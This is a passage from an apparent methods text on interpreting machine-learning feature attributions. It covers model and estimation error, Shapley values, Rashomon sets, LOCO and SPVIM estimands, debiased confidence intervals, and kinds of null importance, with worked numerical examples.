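The estimated curve can be wrong in two ways, as population C from the dispute over leaving features out shows. There $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, the correlation is 0.8 and the fitted model is $2x_1$, so cases with $X_2 = 1$ have an average outcome of 1.8 but an average output of 1.6. Freiesleben and colleagues call this gap the *model error*, and more data for evaluating $f$ will not close it. If an analyst estimates the 1.6 from a sample and gets 1.63, the further gap of 0.03 is the *estimation error*. Repeated runs of SHAP on one fixed model vary only because of estimation error, so the spread of their scores does not measure how far the model is from the population.

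To assess the model error, one has to consider the other models that training could have produced. Write $g$ for the calculation and $D$ for the training data, which vary from sample to sample. The expected squared model error is then

$$E_D\big[(g(m) - g(f))^2\big] = \big(g(m) - E_D[g(f)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D[g(f)].$$

The last term is the variance between retrained models, which an analyst can estimate by retraining on resampled data, though this may understate it. In the school example, most of the uncertainty came from model error. But retraining doesn't reveal the bias, the gap between the retrained models' average estimate and the true value. To get an interval that covers both kinds of error, Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its fitted models average to $m$ over all possible training sets. They acknowledge that this assumption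 is strong and can't be tested.

Many common algorithms violate the assumption by design. Lasso, for example, penalizes the coefficients, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Leaving out features has the same effect. If an analyst in population C always trains on $X_1$ alone, every model fitted to a large sample will be close to $1.8x_1$, and every estimate of the average outcome at $X_2 = 1$ will be close to 1.44. More data will narrow the interval around 1.44, even though the true value is 1.8.

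An analyst can check a particular answer for bias by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Among new cases with $X_2$ near 1, the outcomes would exceed this model's predictions by 0.36 on average. But the check requires the outcomes of those cases, and their average is already the answer the analyst wanted, so an analyst with enough data to detect the bias has less need for the model.

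### Equally accurate models with different scores

The usual evidence that $f$ is close to $m$ is a low error on new cases. The expected squared error is the sum of two parts, the noise that even $m$ cannot predict and the mean squared distance between $f$ and $m$:

$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] + E\big[(f(X) - m(X))^2\big].$$

A test measures only the sum of the noise and the network's distance from $m$. The network's error of 8.9 on the school grades could be almost all noise, in which case the network predicts nearly as well as possible, or it could be mostly distance from $m$. If many pupils had identical features, we could estimate the noise as half the average squared difference between the grades of matching pupils, but with dozens of recorded features, hardly any pupils match.

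Suppose the analyst somehow knows that $f$ is close to $m$. Its scores can still be far from those of $m$. Let $Y = 2X_1$ plus noise with variance 4, and let the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The optimal predictor is $2x_1$, with a mean squared error of 4. Replacing it with $2x_2$ adds $4E[(X_1 - X_2)^2]$, which is only 0.08. Two other models do about as well:

| Model | Mean squared error | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
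|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 (true) | 4.00 | (2, 0) | (1.01, 0.99) |
| x1 + x2 | 4.02 | (1, 1) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 2x2 | 4.08 | (0, 2) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| 4x1 − 2x2 | 4.08 | (4, −2) | (1.03, 0.97) |

These models have opposite marginal scores, yet an analyst would struggle to tell them apart by their errors. On 100 new cases, $2x_2$ has a lower error than the true function about a quarter of the time. The expected difference between the two errors doesn't reach twice its standard error until there are about 800 cases.

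Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish *predictive accuracy*, how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. They recommend making both as high as possible. But here both can be high and the conclusion still wrong. The model $2x_2$ predicts almost as well as any model could, and its marginal scores of $(0, 2)$ describe it perfectly. Yet it would be wrong to infer that $X_1$ adds nothing to $X_2$, because the reverse is true. The inference also needs continuity, the premise that functions close to $m$ get answers close to the right one.

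Murdoch and colleagues also require *stability*, meaning that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change when the data or the model change slightly. This would often catch the problem, because retraining on new samples would sometimes reverse the scores. It would not catch the problem for the analyst in population C who always trains on $X_1$ alone, because that analyst's models are all wrong in the same way.

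### Why the conditional scores barely move

Conditional scores satisfy the continuity premise. To see why, take two models $f$ and $h$ and subtract their conditional values for the same set of features:

$$v^{f}_{\text{cond}}(S) - v^{h}_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) - h(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The right-hand side averages the disagreement between the models over members of the population who share the known values. If the models agree on every case that can occur, this average is 0 for every set, so all their conditional scores are equal. Marginal values can still differ, because they also depend on inputs that never occur.

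If the models agree only approximately, let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square of $f(X) - h(X)$ over the population. Averaging never increases a mean square, so the difference between the two models' values for a set has a root mean square of at most $\varepsilon$. Adding feature $i$ to the set replaces a coarser average of $f(X) - h(X)$ with a finer one. The mean square of that change is the finer average's mean square minus the coarser one's, so it is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The difference between the two models' scores for $i$ is a weighted average of these changes over the sets $S$, so its root mean square is also at most $\varepsilon$.

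For $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, $\varepsilon$ is the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28. The conditional scores of the two models differ by 0.14 in root mean square, while their marginal scores differ by 2. The bound is most useful when $h$ is the optimal predictor, because $\varepsilon^2$ is then how much the error of $f$ exceeds the minimum. A model whose error is within 0.08 of the minimum has conditional scores within 0.28 of the true ones, in root mean square. This is an average over the population, so the scores of a few unusual people can be much further off.

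The bound applies to exact scores, but an analyst has to estimate the conditional distributions. Freiesleben and colleagues warn that estimating them can be harder than the original prediction problem.

The stability also makes the scores almost useless for deciding which of the two features the population regression function depends on. The outcome depends on $X_1$ alone once both features are known, but $X_2$ scores 0.99, and it would score 1.01 if the features' roles were reversed. Even a tiny estimation error would hide that difference of 0.02. The scores can still support the claim that each feature carries information about the outcome.

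It is also less clear what question the conditional scores answer. The five steps are supposed to begin with a scientific question, but the one that Freiesleben and colleagues match with conditional Shapley values asks for a feature's "fair share" in a prediction. They define "fair" only by the Shapley formula, so the question comes from the method. The individual values $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ are easier to connect to a scientific question. When $f$ equals the population regression function, they are average outcomes, which researchers wanted to know long before they had Shapley values.

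Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that marginal sampling is inadequate for scientific inference because it generates unrealistic cases. They mention that Watson also considers conditional sampling faithful to the phenomenon, although he takes the conclusions to be about causes, which they think requires further assumptions. Their conclusion about marginal sampling is too strong as a general rule. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, every combination of the two features is possible, however rare, so the population determines the marginal scores of $m$, which are $(2, 0)$. An analyst could use these scores to answer the question that the conditional scores leave open. However, small errors in $f$ become larger errors in the marginal scores. Here, two models that differ by 0.28 have marginal scores that differ by 2. An analyst with plenty of data may still be able to estimate the marginal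 scores well enough, unless one feature is an exact copy of the other.

### Scoring many good models at once

Another response to the table of near-equal models is to examine the whole *Rashomon set* instead of interpreting one model. This set contains every model in some class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each interpret a single model can draw different conclusions from the same data. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed *model class reliance*, the range of a feature's importance over the Rashomon set.

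This replaces the premise that $f$ is close to $m$ with the premise that $m$ is somewhere in the set, which is much easier to accept. If every model in the set uses a feature, then $m$ uses it too. In the example, we can measure importance by the coefficients of linear models. Among the models with a mean squared error of at most 4.05, the coefficient of $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and that of $x_2$ lies between −1.6 and 1.6. We can conclude that $m$ uses $x_1$, but we can't tell whether it uses $x_2$. This conclusion is correct, and neither kind of Shapley value for a single model could establish it.

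The conclusion depends on the margin, though. If we allow errors of up to 4.10, the coefficient of $x_1$ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 4.2, and we can no longer rule out 0. These figures use exact errors. If we instead estimate the errors from only 100 test cases, the measured difference between the errors of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ has a standard error of about 0.11, so a margin of 0.05 could easily exclude the true function.

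*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Donnelly and colleagues, addresses this dependence on the sample. When they resampled the data, both the size of the Rashomon set and the range of importance were unstable. Their method therefore draws many bootstrap samples (datasets made by drawing records at random with replacement), finds the good models for each, and collects a feature's importance across all of them. An analyst can then report the average importance or the range that contains the middle half of the values. The method works with almost any measure of importance.

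This is a clear improvement on a single model. But if 80% of the good models use a feature, we can't conclude that it matters with probability 0.8, because that 80% depends on which models the analyst allowed into the class. The class may also exclude $m$. For example, if $Y = X_1^2$ plus noise and $X_1$ is standard normal, the best linear model gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 0, and all the good linear models will give it little importance.

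### Link uncertainty

Even an analyst who had $m$ itself would know only how the recorded outcomes vary with the recorded features. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that understanding a phenomenon also requires outside evidence that the model is connected to it in the right way. She calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

Her first example is economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Explaining why a real city is segregated requires evidence that people there moved because of such preferences, which researchers only tested years later.

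Sullivan then compares three neural networks whose inner workings are equally hard to understand. The first recognises melanoma in photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so there is little link uncertainty, at least for white skin, which made up most of the training data. The second predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It had unexpected difficulty with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

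The third network used photographs from dating sites to predict which of two people self-identified as gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation originates in exposure to hormones before birth. Sullivan objects that many of the features it tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs.

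In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, the question about hormones is not identifiable, however well that network predicts. The photographs and labels could be exactly the same whether hormones shape faces or only grooming and posing differ, so $m$ could be the same too. Any attribution score calculated from $m$ and the distribution of the photographs would then also be the same.

Scores can still help show that a link is missing. Sullivan gives the example of a classifier meant to distinguish dogs from wolves. If a saliency map shows that the classifier relies on snow in the background, its developers can reject it without knowing anything more about how it works.

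In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain and misidentifies the obstacle. She regards them as phenomenological models, which are well grounded in observation but leave open what produces the patterns they capture. She thinks the obstacle is *mechanism uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge about the causal mechanisms behind those patterns. The term suits the network trained on medical records, since tests had shown that the records predict disease and the open question was why, which calls for experiments on mechanisms. It suits the melanoma network less well, because the pattern itself is in doubt for darker skin, and resolving that doubt requires photographs of more patients.

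### Explanations that leave the model out

A scientist can sometimes arrive at a true explanation without a true model, or even a good one. Lawler and Sullivan (2020), in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, distinguish two ways a model can be involved in an explanation. In a *model explanation*, the core of the explanation is identical to the core of the model's content. An explanation is *model-induced* if building or using the model was a decisive part of arriving at it, whether or not the explanation mentions anything in the model.

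One of Lawler and Sullivan's examples is the honeybee, which often leaves a food source before filling its crop. Biologists explained this with a model that assumes, among other things, an arbitrarily large population and no overlap between generations. Both assumptions are false. The resulting explanation is that bees maximise their energy efficiency rather than their rate of energy intake. Lawler and Sullivan point out that this is a claim about bees, and it does not need to repeat the false assumptions.

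The biologist's gene fits the same pattern. If silencing it shows that leukaemia cells need the gene to survive the drug, the explanation of the patients' response will refer to the gene and the cells, not to the fitted model or the score. The explanation would therefore be no weaker if $f$ was far from $m$, or if the marginal scores could easily have favoured another gene. Both considerations matter earlier, when she is deciding how many experiments to pay for.

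### When a score counts as evidence

At that stage she needs to know how much the score raises the chance that the gene matters. A score is evidence for a hypothesis $H$ if a score like it is more probable when $H$ is true than when $H$ is false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid H)}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

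In the example with a correlation of 0.99, suppose the true function is either $2x_1$ or $2x_2$, and an analyst picks whichever has the lower error on 100 records. The analyst picks $2x_1$ about 76% of the time if it is the true function, and about 24% of the time if $2x_2$ is. Marginal scores of $(2, 0)$ at $(1, 1)$ are therefore about 3 times as likely if the true function is $2x_1$ as if it is $2x_2$. With 800 records, they are about 43 times as likely. The same scores can be weak or strong evidence depending on how much data the analyst used to choose the model, so the strength of the evidence can't be determined from the scores alone.

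In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 genes are causes of the patients' response to a drug. Of the 40 genes with the highest scores, 20 are causes and 20 are not.

| Invented example | Causal genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 960 |
| In the top 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of being in the top 40 | 50% | 2.1% |

Before seeing the scores, the odds that a given gene is a cause are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. The likelihood ratio for a place in the top 40 is 0.5 divided by 20/960, which is 24. Multiplying the odds by 24 gives even odds, so a place in the top 40 raises a gene's probability of being a cause from 4% to 50%. The score is strong evidence, but the biologist should still expect half of her experiments on these genes to fail.

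A low score is much weaker evidence against a gene being a cause than a high score is for it. The 960 genes outside the top 40, which she would ignore, include 20 causes, half of the total. The probability that any one of these genes is a cause has only fallen from 4% to 2%.

The result also depends on how many of the genes are causes. If only 4 of the 1,000 were causes and the likelihood ratio were still 24, a gene in the top 40 would have about a 9% probability of being a cause. The probability also depends on the hypothesis. If 15 of the 20 genes in the top 40 that are not causes are closely correlated with a cause, the probability that a gene in the top 40 is a cause is still one half, but the probability that it is either a cause or closely correlated with one is 35 in 40. That could be enough for a biologist looking for a region of the genome to study, but not for one choosing a drug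 target.

Evidence in this sense requires a track record, because the 50% and the 2.1% have to come from problems with known answers, such as the gene simulation by Chen and colleagues. It does not require $f$ to be close to $m$. A poor model whose rankings often find the right genes gives better evidence than an accurate one whose rankings do not. A track record from one problem may not carry over to another. If the real genes are more strongly correlated than the simulated ones, or there are fewer patients, a likelihood ratio of 24 in the simulation might be only 3 in the clinic. A place in the top 40 would then raise the probability from 4% to 11%, and about eight in nine of the experiments would fail.

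## Estimating a feature's importance in the population

A biologist who wants a track record for her scores needs problems with known answers, which are rare outside simulations. A statistician would instead start by defining a feature's importance as a numerical property of the population, called an estimand, and then work out how to estimate it. The fitted model is only a tool for doing so. If two teams train different models on the same patients and get different estimates of this number, at least one team is wrong, whereas both can be right if their scores describe the models themselves.

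Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, distinguish algorithmic importance, which describes one fitted model, from population importance, which does not depend on the estimation method. Their intended users include hospital administrators who need to know which measurements to collect to predict how patients will fare. These users are not interested in a particular model, since they may not have trained one yet.

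### Three estimands

The simplest estimand is LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out". It is the amount by which the lowest achievable error rises when feature $j$ is no longer available. With squared error,

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \min_{g} E\big[(Y - g(X_{-j}))^2\big] - \min_{f} E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. To estimate it, an analyst trains one model with the feature and another without it, then compares their errors on new cases. Permutation importance keeps the same model and shuffles the feature, but LOCO lets the second model make up for the missing feature by relying more on the others.

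Williamson and Feng's measure, the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), puts the same kind of quantity into the Shapley formula. The value $v(S)$ is the best accuracy that any model could achieve with the features in $S$, so a feature's score is the average gain in achievable accuracy from adding it, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. The analyst can measure accuracy by $R^2$, by the proportion of correct labels or in other ways. With $R^2$ and only linear models allowed, SPVIM is the average that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed for regression in 1980. Whitehouse and colleagues describe SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, as equivalent to SPVIM but with only heuristic arguments for its confidence intervals.

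Whitehouse and colleagues study a third estimand. They take the marginal Shapley values of the population regression function $m$ and average their squares or absolute values over the population.

Populations A and B from the first section, which led to the same fitted model $2x_1$, show how these estimands differ. The outcome is $2X_1$ plus noise in A and $1.2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise in B. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8 in both.

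| Estimand | Population A: x1, x2 | Population B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO (rise in mean squared error) | 1.44, 0 | 0.52, 0.36 |
| SPVIM (share of explained variance) | 2.72, 1.28 | 2.26, 2.10 |
| Mean squared SHAP of m | 4, 0 | 1.44, 1 |

Each of these estimands distinguishes A from B, which no score of the fitted model $2x_1$ could do. In population A, only SPVIM is nonzero for $X_2$. In a linear population, correlation between features doesn't change the mean squared SHAP score, which is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, but LOCO shrinks as other features become better substitutes.

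### Accuracy is the easy case

Any estimate has to use fitted models in place of the best possible ones, but this adds little error to LOCO and SPVIM. Suppose there is a single standard normal feature $X$, with $Y = 2X$ plus noise of variance 1, and the training algorithm shrinks coefficients slightly and returns $1.9x$. The best achievable squared error is 1. The 0.1 error in the coefficient raises this by only $0.1^2$, to 1.01, because the error curve is flat near its minimum.

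This flatness makes valid confidence intervals possible. An interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. If the distance between the fitted model and the best one shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ and becomes negligible compared with the interval's width. Many flexible learning algorithms can meet that condition when the target function is reasonably smooth.

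The other obstacle is the number of sets. With 20 features, SPVIM would need over a million models. Williamson and Feng therefore draw sets at random, about as many as there are cases, with probabilities that strongly favour very small and very large sets. In the 20-feature example, any particular single feature is 48,620 times as likely to be drawn as any particular set of ten. They train one model for each distinct set, which means fewer models than draws because the same sets come up repeatedly. They then measure each model's accuracy on held-out cases and solve a least-squares problem for the scores, forcing the scores to add up to the estimated accuracy with all the features minus that with none. Their intervals allow for error from sampling both the cases and the sets.

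In a test on predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms produced similar estimates of feature importance. We would hope for this agreement if the estimates describe the patients, but algorithms that share a bias would also agree.

### The bias left by plugging in a model

Mean squared SHAP lacks this flatness. In the example with one feature, the SHAP score of $m$ at $x$ is $2x$, so the mean squared score is 4. Suppose the analyst fits $\hat m(x) = 1.9x$. Exact scores take a long time to compute when there are many features, so the analyst also trains a second model to predict them, and it returns $\hat\phi(x) = 1.8x$. The obvious estimate is the average of the squared predictions, which is 3.24.

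The general reason for the gap is visible if we write the error in the scores as $\hat\phi - \phi$:

$$E[\hat\phi(X)^2] - E[\phi(X)^2] = 2E\big[\phi(X)\{\hat\phi(X) - \phi(X)\}\big] + E\big[\{\hat\phi(X) - \phi(X)\}^2\big].$$

The last term, $0.04$ in the example, is the square of the error, as before, but the term before it, $-0.80$, is proportional to the error.

With 10,000 new cases, the usual 95% interval around this estimate is 3.24 ± 0.09, far from the true value of 4. More data can make this problem worse. If the error in the scores shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, going from a thousand cases to a million narrows the interval by a factor of 32 but reduces the bias only by a factor of 10, so the bias grows relative to the interval's width.

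### What the correction terms do

Whitehouse and colleagues remove the part of the bias that is proportional to the error. They use pairs of cases, because a marginal Shapley value compares a case $X$ with a background record $X'$. Write $\psi(X, X'; \hat m)$ for the score of the feature at $X$ when absent features take their values from the single record $X'$. For the mean squared score, the corrected quantity is

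$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\big\{\psi(X, X'; \hat m) - \hat\phi(X)\big\} + \hat\alpha(X')\big\{Y' - \hat m(X')\big\},$$

which they average over all pairs of cases that were not used for training.

The middle term compares the learned scores with the scores $\hat m$ implies. In the example, $\hat m$ implies a score of $1.9x$ and the learned score is $1.8x$, so the term averages $2 \times 1.8 \times 0.1 = 0.36$ and raises the estimate to 3.60.

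The last term uses the recorded outcomes. The residual $Y' - \hat m(X')$ averages zero at every value of the features if $\hat m$ is right, so a nonzero average at some value means $\hat m$ is wrong there. The weight $\hat\alpha$ converts these errors into a correction to the estimate. With one feature the weight is $2\hat\phi(X')$, so the term averages $2 \times 1.8 \times (2 - 1.9) = 0.36$, and the estimate becomes 3.96.

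The remaining error is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between the coefficients in $1.8x$ and $2x$. An interval from 10,000 new cases is now about 3.96 ± 0.13. It is wider than before because it accounts for noise in the outcomes, but it contains 4.

The corrections work only if the analyst estimates $\phi$, $m$ and the weights accurately enough. For the mean squared score, the error in $\hat\phi$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, but the errors in the other estimates enter as products, so a very good estimate of one quantity can compensate for a poor estimate of another.

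### Smoothing the absolute value

The mean absolute score, which most software reports, creates an extra problem. The corrections depend on how the estimate responds to a small change in $\phi$, but the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at 0. Many features don't matter for some people, so it would be unrealistic to assume that nobody's score is near 0.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$, which equals 0 at 0 and is almost exactly $|u|$ except near 0. With $\beta = 10$, a score of 0.5 counts as 0.49995, but a score of 0.05 counts as only 0.023. A larger $\beta$ makes the replacement more accurate but also sharpens its bend at 0, which magnifies errors in $\hat\phi$. The analyst therefore has to increase $\beta$ with the sample size $n$, but not too quickly. If small nonzero scores are no more crowded than larger ones, $\beta$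 should grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and more slowly than $n^{1/2}$.

The drawback is that $\hat\phi$ has to be more accurate. Even when $\beta$ grows as slowly as permitted, the error of $\hat\phi$ has to shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$. A learning algorithm whose error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ is therefore accurate enough for the mean squared score but not for the mean absolute score. Analysts should report the mean squared score unless they have a strong reason to prefer absolute values.

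### Overlap between real and recombined cases

Marginal Shapley values depend on what $m$ does with recombined cases, in which some features come from one person and the rest from another. But recorded outcomes exist only for real people. If $\hat m$ is wrong about recombined cases, the analyst can find out only from the real cases that resemble them, and those may be few. The weight $\hat\alpha$ therefore contains a ratio for each set $S$:

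$$\omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination $x$ would be if the features in $S$ were independent of the others, and the denominator is how common it really is. The ratio is large for a tall person who weighs very little, so that person's residual gets a large weight.

Whitehouse and colleagues assume that any combination of feature values that can occur among recombined cases can also occur among real ones, and vice versa. This excludes features that are exact copies of others or are calculated from them, such as $X_3 = X_1X_2$. They also assume that the average of $\omega_S$ raised to some power slightly above 2 is finite, and they call this assumption mild.

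The assumption is restrictive when features are strongly dependent. For two jointly normal features with correlation $\rho$, the average of $\omega^q$ is finite only if $|\rho| < 1/q$, so the assumption requires a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5. The average of $\omega^2$ is 1.14 when the correlation is 0.3 and 3.8 when it is 0.49. It is infinite from 0.5 upwards, where a few unusual cases can dominate the correction. The running example has a correlation of 0.8, so the theorem does not cover it. The estimand is still defined, and an analyst who knew that $m$ was linear could estimate it without these weights. But an analyst who wants a flexible model can't count on the interval when the features are strongly correlated.

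LOCO and SPVIM avoid the problem because they never evaluate a model on a recombined case. However, they measure how much a feature contributes to accuracy rather than how $m$ responds to its inputs.

### The experiments

Whitehouse and colleagues tested only part of this theory in their experiments. They generated five correlated normal features and an outcome that combined sine, cosine and other nonlinear terms with noise. They calculated the second feature's SHAP score at 200 points from the true function, using 12,000 background records, and trained neural networks to predict this score with and without the corrections. They either fitted $\hat m$ on half of the data and $\hat\phi$ on the other half, or fitted both on all the data. They repeated everything with six random seeds, at sample sizes from 500 to 20,000.

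| Method | Mean squared error, n = 500 | Mean squared error, n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections, data split in half | 1.745 | 0.288 |
| Corrections, all data used for both | 0.681 | 0.141 |

These rows differ in two ways, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the corrections, but Whitehouse and colleagues say that the corrections consistently improved accuracy. The setting was favourable because they calculated the density ratios from a normal distribution and the features were normally distributed.

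The larger limitation is that the experiments measured errors in individual scores, but not how often a 95% interval for the mean squared or mean absolute score contained the true value. The case for the intervals therefore rests on proofs about what happens as the sample size approaches infinity, which don't establish whether 2,000 cases are enough.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a hundred teams each draw a new sample from the population, train their own models and compute the corrected interval for the mean squared score. If the assumptions hold and the samples are large, about 95 of the intervals will contain the mean squared SHAP score of $m$. All the teams are estimating this same number, and the interval accounts for how the trained model varies from sample to sample.

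Now suppose that each team computes an ordinary interval around the scores of its own fitted model, treating that model as fixed. About 95 of those intervals will also contain their targets, but each target is the mean squared score of that team's own model. The team with scores of $1.8x$ reports 3.24 ± 0.09, and the mean squared score of its model is indeed 3.24. The interval covers only estimation error, and more data would not move its target from 3.24 to 4.

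The corrected interval is still only for an average over the population, so a refused applicant can't use it to judge the uncertainty in their own scores. It also covers only one feature at a time. In a table of 20 features with correct 95% intervals, an average of one interval will miss the true value.

### When the interval includes zero

Researchers often want to know whether a feature matters at all. If $m$ ignores the feature, the normal approximation behind the interval fails, because every score is exactly 0 and so is the variance that determines the interval's width. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a fixed minimum for the estimated variance. With a minimum of 1 and 10,000 cases, the interval is never narrower than ±0.02. For such a feature, an analyst can then say that the mean squared score is at most about 0.02, which may be enough, but not that it is exactly 0.

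Even an exact zero would leave open what the feature is irrelevant to. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye distinguish five kinds of null in *Null importance*:

| Null | Feature j is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it alone never changes the output of f |
| Marginal | it is independent of the outcome |
| Conditional | it is independent of the outcome among cases that agree on all other features |
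| Risk-based | the best model in a given class does no worse without it |
| Causal | setting it to a different value would not change the distribution of the outcome |

Only the functional null is about a fitted model. The risk-based null is about the population, given a class of models and a loss, and the choice of loss can determine whether a feature counts as relevant. For example, a feature that changes how variable the outcome is, but not its average, is relevant in the conditional sense but irrelevant in the risk-based sense under squared error, because the best prediction is then the average outcome.

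### When two nulls agree

Some of these nulls coincide under certain conditions. The risk-based and conditional nulls agree if the model class contains the truth and predicting the outcome's whole distribution correctly minimizes the loss. The marginal and causal nulls agree if an experimenter assigned the feature at random. The functional and conditional nulls agree if $f$ gives the outcome exactly and varies smoothly enough with the feature, and if the other features never determine that feature. Observational data with noisy outcomes rarely meet these last conditions.

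Independence between the features does less than one might expect. If feature $j$ is independent of the others, then the conditional null implies the marginal one, but the reverse fails. Toss two fair coins and let the outcome be 1 if they differ. Each coin alone carries no information about the outcome, yet together they determine it. (One of the paper's own examples of a marginal null without a conditional one does not work. It sets $Y = X_1$, and once $X_1$ is known, no other feature can add anything.)

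A restricted class of models can also make a redundant feature look relevant. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_1^2$. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$. But if the analyst allows only linear models, removing $X_2$ makes prediction much worse, because no linear function of $X_1$ approximates $X_1^2$ well over this range.

### What a Shapley value of zero establishes

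Raskutti and colleagues ask which null hypothesis each method targets and whether the method's zeros identify that null. LOCO's zeros identify the risk-based null because that null is defined as LOCO being 0. Shapley averages of accuracy, such as SPVIM and SAGE, target the same null, but their zeros do not identify it.

Their counterexample is a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences $Y$. Each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1, and $X_1$ also has variance 1. $X_1$ alone explains 1 unit of the variance of $Y$, $X_2$ alone explains 2, and $X_3$ alone explains 3. A set of features explains as much as its last member in the chain, because once that member is known, the earlier ones give no further information about $Y$.

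| Feature | Alone | Added last (LOCO) | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| x3 | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |

$X_1$ adds 1 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and adds nothing otherwise, so its score is 1/3. This positive score does not mean that the best model needs $X_1$.

The reverse inference is valid. If a feature's exact SPVIM is 0, the feature adds nothing to any set of other features, including the set of all the others. This is because extra information never lowers the best achievable accuracy, so there are no negative gains to cancel positive ones. In the coin example, each coin adds nothing alone but provides the whole gain when it is added second, so SPVIM gives each coin half the credit rather than 0.

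Shapley values of predictions have the opposite pattern. As the earlier examples showed, a feature that $f$ never uses has marginal scores of 0, but cancellation can also produce a 0. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because slopes along the path can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues prove a similar one-way result for Shapley values based on interventions, though their proof requires that intervening on the feature make no difference, whichever other features are already set. They mention conditional Shapley values without analysing them, but the running example shows that those values identify neither the functional nor the conditional null, since $x_2$ scores 0.8 in population A, where it is irrelevant in both senses.

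Averaging the squared scores of $m$ over many cases is more informative than looking at one case. With two features and the overlap that Whitehouse and colleagues assume, a mean squared SHAP of exactly 0 means that $m$ ignores the feature. If $x_1$ scores 0 everywhere, then by the Shapley formula $m$ must be a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. In such a sum, the score of $x_1$ is its own term minus that term's average, so the term must be constant. The overlap assumption rules out the earlier example, where two features were always equal and cancellation hid one of them at every real case.

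One way to repair Shapley averages of accuracy is to take a feature's smallest gain over all sets instead of the average. Zheng and Raskutti call this MinShap. It correctly gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the chain a score of 0, but it also gives both coins a score of 0, because each adds nothing by itself. MinShap identifies the risk-based null only if a feature that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to larger ones.

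### The nulls in simulations and tumour data

Raskutti and colleagues tested these distinctions on ten simulated populations. Each had 18 features: 12 were noise, and six had a designed role, such as being a copy of another feature or an early link in a chain. They generated seven datasets at each of three sample sizes, 50, 500 and 5,000. They then measured the share of total importance that each method assigned to features that were irrelevant under each null. They gave most of the methods that score a function the true function, so fitting errors did not affect those methods, but the methods based on accuracy had to train models.

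SAGE did worse than every other method on the chains because it credited the early links. But those links are irrelevant only in the conditional, functional and risk-based senses. They are associated with the outcome and cause it, so a researcher interested in association or causation would count the same result as a success.

LOCO failed on features that came in nearly identical pairs. Removing one member of a pair hardly affected accuracy, so all six designed features had tiny scores, and estimation error gave the 12 noise features scores of about the same size. LOCO also missed features that mattered only through interactions, because the trained models had not learned the interactions well enough. A method can therefore identify a null perfectly in the population but fail to identify it in a sample. MinShap gave every feature a score of 0 in the populations with interactions, as expected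 from the coin example, and also in a population where each relevant feature had a highly correlated proxy.

They then applied twelve methods to 461 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, using 300 molecular features that distinguish ductal from lobular cancers. The features were heavily redundant, with a typical feature's strongest correlation with any other being 0.72. MinShap again gave every feature a score of 0. Correlation, LOCO and SAGE spread importance over many features, while other methods concentrated it on a few.

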